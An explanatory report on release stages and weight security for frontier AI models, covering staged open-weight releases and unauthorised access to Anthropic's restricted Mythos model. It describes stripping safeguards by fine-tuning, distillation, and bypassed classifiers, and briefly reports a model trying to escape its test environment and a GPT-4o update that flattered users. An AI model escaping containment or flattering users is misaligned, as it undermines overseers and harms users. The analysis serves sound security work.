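# Irreversible release stages and access control for frontier model weights

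## What can and cannot be undone when a model is released

Releasing an AI model means letting more people use it or giving them the model itself. Developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time, usually do this in steps. They train a model, let their own staff use it, admit a few outside customers, open it to the public, and sometimes put the model file online for anyone to download. Access control is the rules and technical barriers that determine who can do what at each step.

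A company can revoke a customer's access in seconds by closing their account, but it cannot retrieve a file that strangers have copied. A company may also try to give up an option permanently, for instance by destroying a key, when a forgotten backup or an emergency procedure could still restore it. Anyone relying on such a step needs to know what enforces it and how to check.

### Weights and hosted access

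A modern AI model is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is usually called a weight, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Training uses enormous amounts of data to adjust the weights until the network makes fewer mistakes. The result is a file of numbers. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper on the timing of open-weight releases.

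Producing that file costs far more than using it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training. The thief still needs the layout of the network, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough computing power to run it, which the report put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

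Most users have only hosted access to a model. They send questions to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and receive only the answers. This lets the developer monitor use, limit its rate, revoke accounts, update safeguards, investigate abuse and switch the model off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them for each downloaded copy. Whoever holds a copy can train it further (fine-tuning), remove its refusals, compress it, build it into other software and pass it on, all without the developer's help or knowledge. The safeguards inside the model offer little protection either. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that a small number of harmful training examples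 can undo a model's safety training.

A developer can take down its download page but can't remove copies already made. Those copies work without contacting the developer, and nobody keeps a list of them. Even if every known holder agreed to delete the file, no one could confirm that all copies were gone. The same is true of leaked models. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral.

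Someone who has a model's weights still needs expensive hardware to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed at least eight high-end graphics chips, which cost about $200,000 excluding servers. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 such chips. These hardware requirements slow the spread of a published model and may matter a good deal for a while, but they are no substitute for a recall, because the developer does not control them and they become easier to meet as hardware gets cheaper. Tse and colleagues add that a well-equipped team can remove the safeguards once and republish the result for everyone else.

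Developers still publish weights because doing so lets outside researchers inspect the model, hospitals or ministries run it without sending data abroad, and smaller firms build on it. Permanence is also part of the appeal. Solaiman and colleagues note that a user who hosts a model locally keeps the same version, whereas a model hosted by someone else can change or disappear without notice.

### Keys, hashes and signatures

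Many of the tools that enforce a release stage come from cryptography. Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can read it. A 256-bit key takes up only 32 bytes, but nobody can find it by guessing. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file changes the hash, so two people can confirm that they have the same file, even one of several terabytes, by comparing hashes. To make a digital signature, the owner signs a file with a private key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly that file.

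Encrypting the weights lets a developer guard a 32-byte key instead of terabytes of data, but a key that small is also easier to steal. RAND discusses side-channel attacks, which infer information from a machine's power use, radio emissions or noise. Many experts consider these attacks too slow to extract a frontier model's weights, but they could extract the key. Cryptographic tools are also poor at proving that no other copy of the weights exists, since matching hashes show only that two copies are identical.

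### Six states and the moves between them

Engineers describe many systems as state machines, meaning a list of states and a list of permitted moves between them. A model release fits this form with six states:

1. **Training.** The weights are still changing, and intermediate versions (checkpoints) pile up.
2. **Internal use.** The developer's staff work with the model.
3. **Limited hosted access.** Selected outsiders use it on the developer's servers.
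4. **General hosted access.** Anyone who accepts the terms can use it there.
5. **Weights shared with partners.** Another organisation runs its own copy.
6. **Weights published.** Anyone can download the file.

A model's release state consists of who may use the model, who holds the weights, and which safeguards are on. A developer that switches off a filter therefore changes the state, even if its customers stay the same, and should treat the change as a release decision.

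*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) places the critical boundary where weights become publicly available. But custody problems start one state earlier, when a partner holds readable weights, because the developer then depends on the partner's security and honesty as well as its own.

Developers don't have to go through the release stages in order. Meta and DeepSeek published the weights of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 on the day they announced the models, while Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 immediately and published the weights eleven days later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for gradual release because it lets a developer watch for unexpected uses and repair its safeguards before the model is fully open. This only works if someone is prepared to halt the release when the limited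 stage reveals problems.

A usable specification therefore lists, for every move, the evidence required, who approves it, what mechanism enforces the new state, how to reverse it, and who checks. The table gives plausible entries for each move, which are not based on any particular company's rules.

| Move | Evidence required | Approvers | Enforcing mechanism | Way back | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
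| Training to internal use | Capability tests; inventory of all copies and checkpoints | Heads of safety and security | Named staff accounts; weights only on controlled servers | Close accounts; delete surplus copies | Internal auditors |
| Internal use to limited hosted access | Tests of safeguards; vetting of each customer | The same, plus a senior executive | List of admitted accounts | Revoke accounts | Outside evaluators |
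| Limited to general hosted access | Record of misuse in the limited stage, and of the repairs | The same | Filters, rate limits, monitoring | Return to the list, or shut the service | Outside testers with ordinary accounts |
| Hosted access to weights shared with partners | Security audit of each partner | Several people, for each copy | Contract; encryption with keys that the developer can withhold | Withhold keys; demand deletion, which is hard to prove | Auditors on the partner's premises |
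| Any earlier state to weights published | Tests after experts have tried to strip the safeguards; comparison with models already available | The developer's highest decision-making body | Control over the upload, which ends with the upload | None | Outside reviewers, before the upload |

The last row is the hardest to fill in honestly. Testing a model as its developer would host it reveals little about what a determined stranger could do with the weights, so Tse and colleagues want developers to attack their own model first, by fine-tuning it for harm, and to repeat the relevant tests whenever the mode of release changes. They sort models into a green zone (publish), a yellow zone (restrict or stage the release) and a red zone (suspend it). Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that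 a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. This limit is manageable for a hosted model, because the developer can act on what it learns later. Developers can't withdraw weights once they are published, so the decision to publish has to rest on the evidence available before upload.

According to Tse and colleagues, in a document Z.AI co-wrote, the company let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights once safety evaluations and release preparations were complete. In their summary, they do not name who approved publication or who outside the company confirmed that the evaluations and preparations were complete.

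### Irreversible in fact and irreversible by design

A release stage is irreversible for a named set of parties when nothing they can do restores the earlier state. The definition names the parties because a chief executive may easily reverse a step that an engineer cannot, and a cloud provider may easily reverse one that the whole company cannot.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because the copies are then outside anyone's control, and it stays irreversible without anyone enforcing it. If new evidence later moves a published model into the red zone, Tse and colleagues can only recommend responses in the surrounding ecosystem.

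A developer can also make a step irreversible on purpose by giving up its own ability to undo it. For example, it could retire a model, encrypt the weights and destroy every copy of the key, which would leave the file on the disk but unusable. RAND's highest security level includes something close to this, called an "irrecoverable key policy". Under this policy, if the holder loses the password or security key, the data are lost and no department can restore access.

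A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over them, and the release becomes final once a single stranger has downloaded a copy. Destroying the key to encrypted weights leaves the developer unable to decrypt them later, even if a customer offers money, a government applies pressure or an intruder obtains an executive's credentials. This is harder to verify than publication, because someone has to show that no other copy of the key and no unencrypted copy of the weights survives on any disk or backup the developer has ever used.

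A careful specification should also admit that destroying the key does not put the capability out of the original developer's reach. Anyone who still has the training data, the code and the computing power can train a similar model again, although this would take time and money, perhaps a great deal of both.

Hosted access has a milder version of the problem. Revoking an account ends the user's access but does not erase what they have already obtained. RAND lists distillation as one way to steal a model. An attacker collects many of the model's answers and trains an imitation on them, and shutting down the service later does not delete that imitation.

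### Reset paths

Someone who wants to quit a social network might change her password to a random string and keep no record of it. Two weeks later, she could click "Forgot password?" and get back in through a link the site sends her. Destroying the password didn't lock her out permanently, because the site had another way in.

A reset path is any sequence of feasible actions that reopens a state that a stage should have closed. People usually build reset paths for good reasons, such as recovering from lost keys, responding to emergencies at night or complying with court orders, but then leave them out of the description of how the system works.

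RAND's catalogue of attacks includes several that exploit exceptions to normal security procedures. Systems have separate procedures for people who have lost a security key. Software teams that normally require several approvals often have a way to make urgent changes without them. Experts also told the researchers about "break glass" access, which lets certain administrators, lawyers or law-enforcement liaisons reach all the relevant encryption keys despite every other layer of defence. The researchers were particularly worried about this kind of access, partly because some of the departments that hold it know little about security.

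Weights can also leak through ordinary oversights, such as a temporary copy that a researcher forgets, checkpoints left over from training, or a backup on a server that the security team does not watch. Uber once lost user data this way, from backups outside its main systems. If a developer claims to have sealed or deleted a model, one leftover checkpoint may be enough to make that claim false.

Closing every such path leaves no recovery procedure, so a mistake becomes as final as a deliberate decision, and a developer could lose the use of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. This is presumably why RAND reserves irrecoverable keys for its highest level. At the third level, it asks for a more modest safeguard, which is that nobody can bypass the approval of sensitive code by at least two people, whether through a "force submit" button or by opening the files directly.

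### The five security levels

Developers and policymakers now rate the protection of weights on a scale from the same 2024 report. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts, including staff of frontier AI companies and government security specialists, and lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories. They range from guessing passwords and bribing employees to an armed break-in and a military takeover. The report sorts attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each class.

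| Level | Whom the system should withstand | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Access controls, logs, standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys; outside penetration tests |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people; narrow software interfaces to the weights; two independent layers of defence |
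| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of weights in use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or specialised sealed hardware; irrecoverable keys; eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The goal for SL5 is worded more weakly than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, while one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most of its attackers. In mid-2024, "Securing AI Model Weights" described SL5 as impossible to achieve, and a separate draft standard has since tried to specify it.

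Attackers' chances of success vary widely. In an example from RAND's (2024) press release, an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are rounded expert judgements about an average technology company with only basic defences. Probably only state operations could use eight of the 38 attack vectors, so a company can defend itself well against criminals without ever having considered those eight.

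The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder a determined major power. RAND offers the levels as a way to compare measures with likely outcomes and says that they are not a compliance regime, so no official body has certified a developer's claim to have reached "SL3".

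The scale also covers less than its name suggests, since it measures only protection against theft, copying and imitation of the weights. A developer at SL4 can still legitimately publish its model if the people with authority over releases agree.

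## Publishing weights in stages: GPT-2, gpt-oss and Mistral Large 4

Developers cannot take back weights once they publish them, so a careful developer has to learn what it can beforehand. OpenAI published small versions of GPT-2 before the largest one. Six years later, it attacked its own gpt-oss model before publishing the weights. The French company Mistral ran Mistral Large 4 on its own servers for about three weeks before publishing the weights.

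### GPT-2: the small versions first

GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, which was new in 2019. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) recalled that it had thought the model useful but feared that people would use it for things like phishing emails. It had trained the model in four sizes and published them from smallest to largest: 124 million weights in February 2019, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. In May it also published sample texts from all four versions, including the two it had not yet released, so that others could practise recognising machine-written text and study the models' biases.

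OpenAI wanted time between the GPT-2 releases to assess the models, discuss their effects on society and see what people did with each one. It saw no significant misuse, which gave it the confidence to publish the largest version.

This kind of staging has two weaknesses. Each release was irreversible, so if OpenAI had found evidence of harm in August, it could have withheld only the last and largest model. OpenAI also could not monitor how people used downloaded copies. Its finding of no significant misuse covered only publicly known misuse, and was based on weaker models than the one it was deciding whether to release.

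In 2020, OpenAI chose hosted access for GPT-3 instead of publishing the weights. It wanted the revenue, and it argued that a company can respond to misuse more easily when it can still adjust access.

### gpt-oss: attacking the model before publishing it

OpenAI published no further language model weights until gpt-oss in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had postponed that release in June, to later in the summer, and again in July, for more safety tests. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, suggested that the safety delay might set a useful precedent. It also pointed out that OpenAI was applying its own framework voluntarily, with no outside oversight.

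OpenAI said in its 2024 comment that a developer should test the modifications a malicious person could feasibly make. For the main test of gpt-oss, its researchers therefore trained the model to be as capable as they could make it in biology and in cybersecurity, the two areas that worried them most. The modified model still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold. It was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI counted these results in favour of publication.

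This is much better evidence than a test of the model as shipped, but it gives an upper limit only if later attackers are no more skilled or better equipped than OpenAI's team was. Methods of improving a finished model keep getting better, and attackers will be able to apply new ones to the weights already published.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published in March 2026, identified no other frontier open-weight model with a reported test of this kind before release. The paper contrasts gpt-oss, whose larger version was then getting over three million downloads a month, with an April 2025 update to the hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the updated GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version, an option it does not have for gpt-oss.

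### What protection survives publication

Filters that run alongside a model do not protect against someone who holds the weights, because that person can run the model without the filters. Researchers have therefore tried to build protection into the weights themselves.

Tamper-resistant training, which tries to make a model hard to retrain for harmful purposes, has not worked well so far. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, current methods can be undone with a few dozen training examples in a few minutes. Developers of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of hostile examples, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found that the best ones last several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. The defences that last longer tend to damage the model's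 general knowledge and fluency. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that held for thousands of steps, though such a defence could still deter a casual user.

Developers can filter training data, removing documents about a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. In a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute found this more than ten times as effective against harmful retraining as defences added after training, with no significant loss of performance.

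Filtering training data seems to work best for whole technical fields. Much of biology consists of specific laboratory findings that a model learns from particular documents, which a developer can leave out. Cybersecurity is harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also reports that filtering did little for general tendencies such as toxicity, and that one version was ineffective on gpt-oss. A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. In one experiment, a model with no knowledge of biological threats answered questions about them well when given a textbook or paper.

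Filtering also has to happen early. If a developer discovers only at the end of a long training run that the filter missed something, it may have to train the model again from scratch. Once the weights are public, the developer can slow their spread by no longer offering the download, or release a safer and better model in the hope that people switch.

### Mistral Large 4: a preview with a date attached

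Mistral opened a public preview of Mistral Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October 2026 and said it would release the weights at the end of the month. Cybernews' *Mistral Le Chonk AI model tests Europe’s AI ambitions* reported that the release was set for 27 October and that cybersecurity experts and government authorities would first test a version with fewer safety restrictions. A Mistral vice president told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, and that the company had expected this and was able to prevent it.

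Mistral published the weights on 29 October, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, two days after the reported date but within the promised month.

Mistral could have stopped at any time before the upload and kept the model on its servers, but it is not known whether any finding would have made it stop. It had announced the publication before the tests were over. The news.at account, which draws on both of Mistral's announcements and the model's documentation, mentions no result that would have cancelled the release and no findings from the authorities. It does report that Mistral conceded the model could make real attacks easier and adjusted its safeguards accordingly. The cause of the two-day delay is unclear. There is therefore no public evidence that the second step depended on the first.

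Mistral also trained the model for three more weeks between previewing and publishing it, which raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming work, from 28% to 41%. Anyone who tested the 6 October version was therefore testing a weaker model than the one released. Mistral was working with security companies during those weeks, and they may well have seen later versions. A release rule could remove this uncertainty by recording the hash of the exact file that the testers examined and requiring new tests if the file changes.

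Mistral's main safety figure is that the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious cybersecurity requests, the highest rate the company measured among open models. This figure would be useful for a hosted model, but it describes published weights only until someone retrains them. Mistral also warned that its server safeguards do not come with the download and that teams running the model themselves must build their own, according to *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com.

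A better argument for publication is that Mistral's model gave attackers less that was new if they could already download stronger ones. In a comparison that Mistral published for another purpose, its model averaged 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, while two other open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 56% and 57%. But on one task in the index, reproducing a real flaw and then fixing it, the preview version had the highest score of any model evaluated, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*.

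### Two proposals for making the stages count

Thinking Machines, an American company that published the open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small in 2026, sets out a fuller sequence in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company would first give defenders hosted access to a model so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted defenders could then fine-tune the model on the company's servers to build better protective tools, and vetted researchers could study its internals. The general public would get monitored access before the company considered publishing the weights.

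Hosted fine-tuning is the unusual step here. Customers train the model on their own data, but the weights stay with the provider, who can watch for misuse and revoke access. This allows more misuse than a service that only answers questions, but less than letting customers download the weights. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in recommending it, though its reasoning is sound regardless.

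The company wants to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each point, and completing the earlier stages does not automatically lead to publication. Its proposal gives the order of the stages, but the company has not yet said what evidence would justify moving from one to the next or what would halt a move. It plans to publish a more detailed framework with "evaluations, access criteria, and stop conditions".

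Thinking Machines' handling of Inkling suggests what such a gate might look like. The company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to become better at dangerous tasks, whereas Thinking Machines mainly trained its models not to refuse them. The altered models were still comparable to open-weight models already available, and the company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

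That standard is reasonable for a single release but risky over a long series, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next, and many small increases can add up to a large one. Thinking Machines itself says that staying behind the most dangerous open models is not sufficient. It also looked at whether Inkling made harmful capabilities easier to use, and it expects its approach to change as its models get closer to the frontier.

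Özcan and colleagues sort models by risk instead. Most could be published openly. A model that exceeds a defined danger threshold but has clear scientific value would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as the UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

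They want government safety institutes to help set the thresholds, because companies currently reach incompatible decisions. In 2025 Anthropic flagged its hosted model Opus 4 as potentially posing a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. This shows that one company's caution achieves little if another publishes something similar. However, general benchmarks do not measure the danger Anthropic was worried about, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally risky.

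The middle tier is vulnerable to leaks because researchers who download the weights can copy them, and a single leak makes them public. A licence does little to prevent this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but people allegedly used them for Chinese military purposes. The sandbox is safer because the weights never leave it, but it rules out some of the research that makes open weights valuable.

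### When waiting is worth the cost

A small calculation shows why a test before publication can be worth a delay. All the numbers in it are invented.

Suppose that publishing a model brings benefits worth 4. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it also does harm worth 100. Not publishing counts as zero. Publishing at once is then worth:

4 − (0.05 × 100) = −1

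Now suppose the developer waits, at a cost of 1, and runs a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm. Out of 100 such models, 95 are safe and pass. Of the five dangerous ones, the test stops four and misses one. The developer publishes 96 models out of 100, so the average benefit is 0.96 × 4 = 3.84. The chance of publishing a dangerous model has fallen to 1%, which makes the expected harm 1. Waiting is worth:

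3.84 − 1 − 1 = +1.84

Waiting therefore beats publishing at once by 2.84. In general, the advantage is *pd*(*H* − *B*) − *c*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches, *H* the harm, *B* the benefit and *c* the cost of delay.

The answer depends on the inputs. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Value in the example | Publish at once if | Wait and test if | Do not publish if |
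|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of danger | 5% | below 1.3% | 1.3% to 12.9% | above 12.9% |
| Harm | 100 | below 29 | 29 to 284 | above 284 |
| Benefit | 4 | above 75 | 2.1 to 75 | below 2.1 |
| Dangerous models caught | 80% | never | above 42% | below 42% |
| Cost of delay | 1 | never | below 2.84 | above 2.84 |
| Safe models stopped by mistake | 0% | never | below 48% | above 48% |

Nobody can measure the chance of danger to within a few percentage points. Someone who puts it at 1% should publish this model immediately. Someone who puts it at 15% should decide against publication without waiting to test, because waiting and testing would be worth −0.48 at that probability. Much of the disagreement about open weights may come from differing estimates like these.

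The test is worth running only if the developer acts on the result. A developer that waits, runs the test and then publishes regardless of the result incurs the loss from delay without avoiding any of the harm, which gives 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, worse than publishing at once. Testing can still help in other ways, such as by giving defenders time to prepare, but it loses most of its value if no result can change the release date.

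This calculation should count only the harm that attackers could not already do with existing models. If they could already do three quarters of the damage, the harm figure drops from 100 to 25, and publishing immediately becomes slightly better than waiting (2.75 against 2.59). This is the reason to compare Inkling or Mistral Large 4 with existing open models.

Waiting is so valuable because publishing weights is irreversible. If the developer could withdraw a dangerous model after a tenth of the harm had occurred, the harm figure would be 10, and publishing at once would be worth 3.5, more than waiting. A company that hosts its model can often do roughly this, so it can sensibly release first and correct later.

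### The case for open weights

The calculation represents the whole benefit of publication as a single number, 4, which supporters of open weights would say is far too low.

Outside researchers can examine an open model without asking its developer for permission. Thinking Machines argues that the field understands how shallow models' refusals are only because researchers could study open weights directly. A company that keeps its weights private decides who may look inside the model and which experiments they may run. With open weights, the company's critics can run the same experiments as its chosen partners, and others can repeat them on exactly the same model.

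Publishing weights also lets more people build AI. People in a hospital or a small firm know things about their work that a distant developer doesn't, and open weights let them use that knowledge to adapt a model. If only a few companies have strong models, everyone else depends on those companies' prices and judgement about what the models should do. Supporters of open weights see this concentration of power as a danger in itself, and it should be weighed along with the danger of misuse.

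Some users also need access that nobody can cut off. Mistral argues, according to Computertrends, that losing access to a model during a cyberattack can itself be a security risk. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw exists before they can fix it, and providers' filters may block this work. Several leading closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored close to zero on one security test because they refused to do the tasks.

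Governments can also interrupt access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that the restriction increased demand for European alternatives. More often, a provider retires a product. Mistral's *Changelog* for 29 September 2026 lists a hosted document-reading model as retiring the next day, with a newer version at the same price. Most customers will not mind such a change, but a laboratory that has validated its procedures on the old version might.

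For these users, irreversibility is the main attraction. A provider can promise to keep a service running, but it may go bankrupt, change its mind or receive a government order. Someone who has downloaded the weights does not have to trust that promise, because no one can remotely switch off a copy running on their own machines. They still need the hardware, however, and all the examples in Mistral Large 4's documentation use eight graphics processors, according to news.at. The model's licence also requires anyone who wants to offer it to others as a service to sign a separate commercial agreement.

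But attackers get the same guarantee. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted operations by state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. OpenAI argues that this would have been impossible if it had published the weights, since the hackers could have run their own copies. Some harm from open models is already well documented. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

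With software flaws, the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on how quickly people fix them. A strong open model helps a defender find a flaw, but the defender then has to fix it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that is still vulnerable. This is the best argument for giving defenders a head start, and it suggests that the head start should be long enough for them to install the fixes as well as find the flaws.

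## Limited hosted release: Claude Mythos Preview and its access failures

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave defenders a head start of this kind in April 2026. It judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at breaking into software for general release, so it let about 50 organisations use the model as a hosted service. Unauthorised users reportedly started using it the same day.

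### The stage as designed

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing and named eleven launch partners besides itself, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Many people depend on these organisations' code, so fixing a flaw in it protects far more than one company.

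On launch day, the software developer Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's reasons for limiting the release. The company said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted to give software makers time to prepare.

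Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, according to *Project Glasswing*, hugobowne's digest of the model's technical documentation. They mostly scanned their own code for flaws. According to claudefa.st, they could access the model through Anthropic's service or through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

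By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic was then admitting about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its entry requirements, roughly quadrupling the list in eight weeks. Anthropic has to rely on each organisation to control which of its employees and contractors use the model.

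Anthropic has restricted the successors of Mythos Preview to a similar list of organisations. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to version 5.1 as limited to a small set of vetted organisations. One security blogger doubts that restricting access still achieves much. The rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls GLM-5.3, a Z.AI model that anyone can download, equally capable. That is an opinion rather than a measurement, and even if it is right, the partners had some months to look for flaws before such a model was freely available.

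### How outsiders got in

Bloomberg first reported on 21 April, two weeks after the launch, that members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview regularly since the day it was announced (summarised in SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. The group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic.

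The unauthorised users still had to find the model, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they guessed its web address. Fortune (2026) reports that they based the guess on what hackers had learned about Anthropic's past practices from Mercor, an AI training start-up. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment.

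Anthropic's August report on the risks from its models described an access failure that April. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a password that lets a program send requests to a model. The contractors, whose firms produce and grade training examples, used the key to reach models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which they could use without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons.

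Bloomberg and Anthropic probably described the same episode, since their accounts match on the month, the vendor setting and the two weeks of access. The reported methods differ (borrowed credentials and a guessed address in one account, an improperly obtained key in the other), but a single break-in could have involved all three. If the episodes were separate, Anthropic's vendors let people gain unauthorized access to its most restricted model twice within a month.

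The path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable through it for roughly two of them, so the path probably existed before the launch and carried over to the new model. Anthropic's own monitoring had not caught the unlisted users, and the company learned about the access from an outside tip. It then contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day. Ninety minutes is less than half a percent of two weeks, so almost all of the exposure came from the delay in detecting the access.

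The contractors got answers from the model, but they did not obtain its weights or any customer data, or get into Anthropic's core networks. Bloomberg's source said that the forum members had not used the model for cybersecurity. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic checked the logs and considered the risk low. He agrees that a biological weapon was an unlikely purpose and would worry far more about someone distilling the model into an imitation. Anthropic defines a successful distillation attack as one that collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts, according to rud.is. A few people typing questions would struggle to collect that many in two weeks, but a program with a working key could do it easily, and Anthropic should be able to tell from the logs whether one did.

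Security specialists found the break-in unremarkable. "This is supply chain 101 wearing an AI costume," said Jeff Brown, a faculty member at the security advisory firm IANS. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026) argues that Anthropic should have anticipated the break-in. An obscure web address stops protecting a model once someone guesses it, and a valid key shows only that the sender has the key, so servers running a restricted model need to check each request against the list of people admitted to that model. The contractors' key worked for models they had no reason to use, so this check was either absent from the vendor environment or much too broad.

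### Eleven months without the biological filters

Anthropic's August report also disclosed a longer and much larger failure on the same platforms. Alongside its models, the company runs classifiers, separate AI models that check questions and answers and block the dangerous ones. It introduced classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where paid workers talk to the models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access without these classifiers and produced around 133 million exchanges.

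Blocking was off because the traffic carried a flag that Anthropic had intended only for internal use. The flag also turned off the record of anything the classifiers would have caught, so no reviewer received an alert. Anyone looking for problems later had to review the conversations directly.

Anthropic had left the vetting of these workers to the vendors. It now writes that many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking to make already known chemical or biological weapons. Such a person could probably have been hired by a vendor as a red-teamer, a tester who deliberately tries to provoke harmful answers. The job would have hidden their intent, since red-teamers routinely ask for such answers.

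To check for misuse, Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to search every message people had sent during the eleven months. The search marked 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and red-teaming accounted for another 378, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful covered knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

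Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, because most of the conversations were short and it believes that helping someone build a weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks. But 133 million exchanges among 50,000 people average about 2,700 each, so many of these workers must have used the models repeatedly, even if each conversation was short. thezvi also doubts that help has to be sustained, because a person stuck on a single step might need only one good answer.

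The search could also miss a dangerous project made up of requests that look harmless one at a time, because it marks individual conversations. Elsewhere in the same report, Anthropic gives such projects as its reason for wanting to keep customers' data for 30 days, as rud.is explains. The review is good evidence against blatant misuse but weaker evidence against misuse spread across many harmless-looking requests.

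The discovery changed an earlier verdict. In February 2026, while the classifiers were still off, Anthropic had published its first risk report and rated the danger of its models helping with known chemical and biological weapons as very low. It had not considered the feedback platforms as a possible source of risk. It has now corrected the February rating to low. (In August it also raised its rating for misaligned models, those that pursue aims their developer did not intend, from very low to low. That change had a different cause, a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

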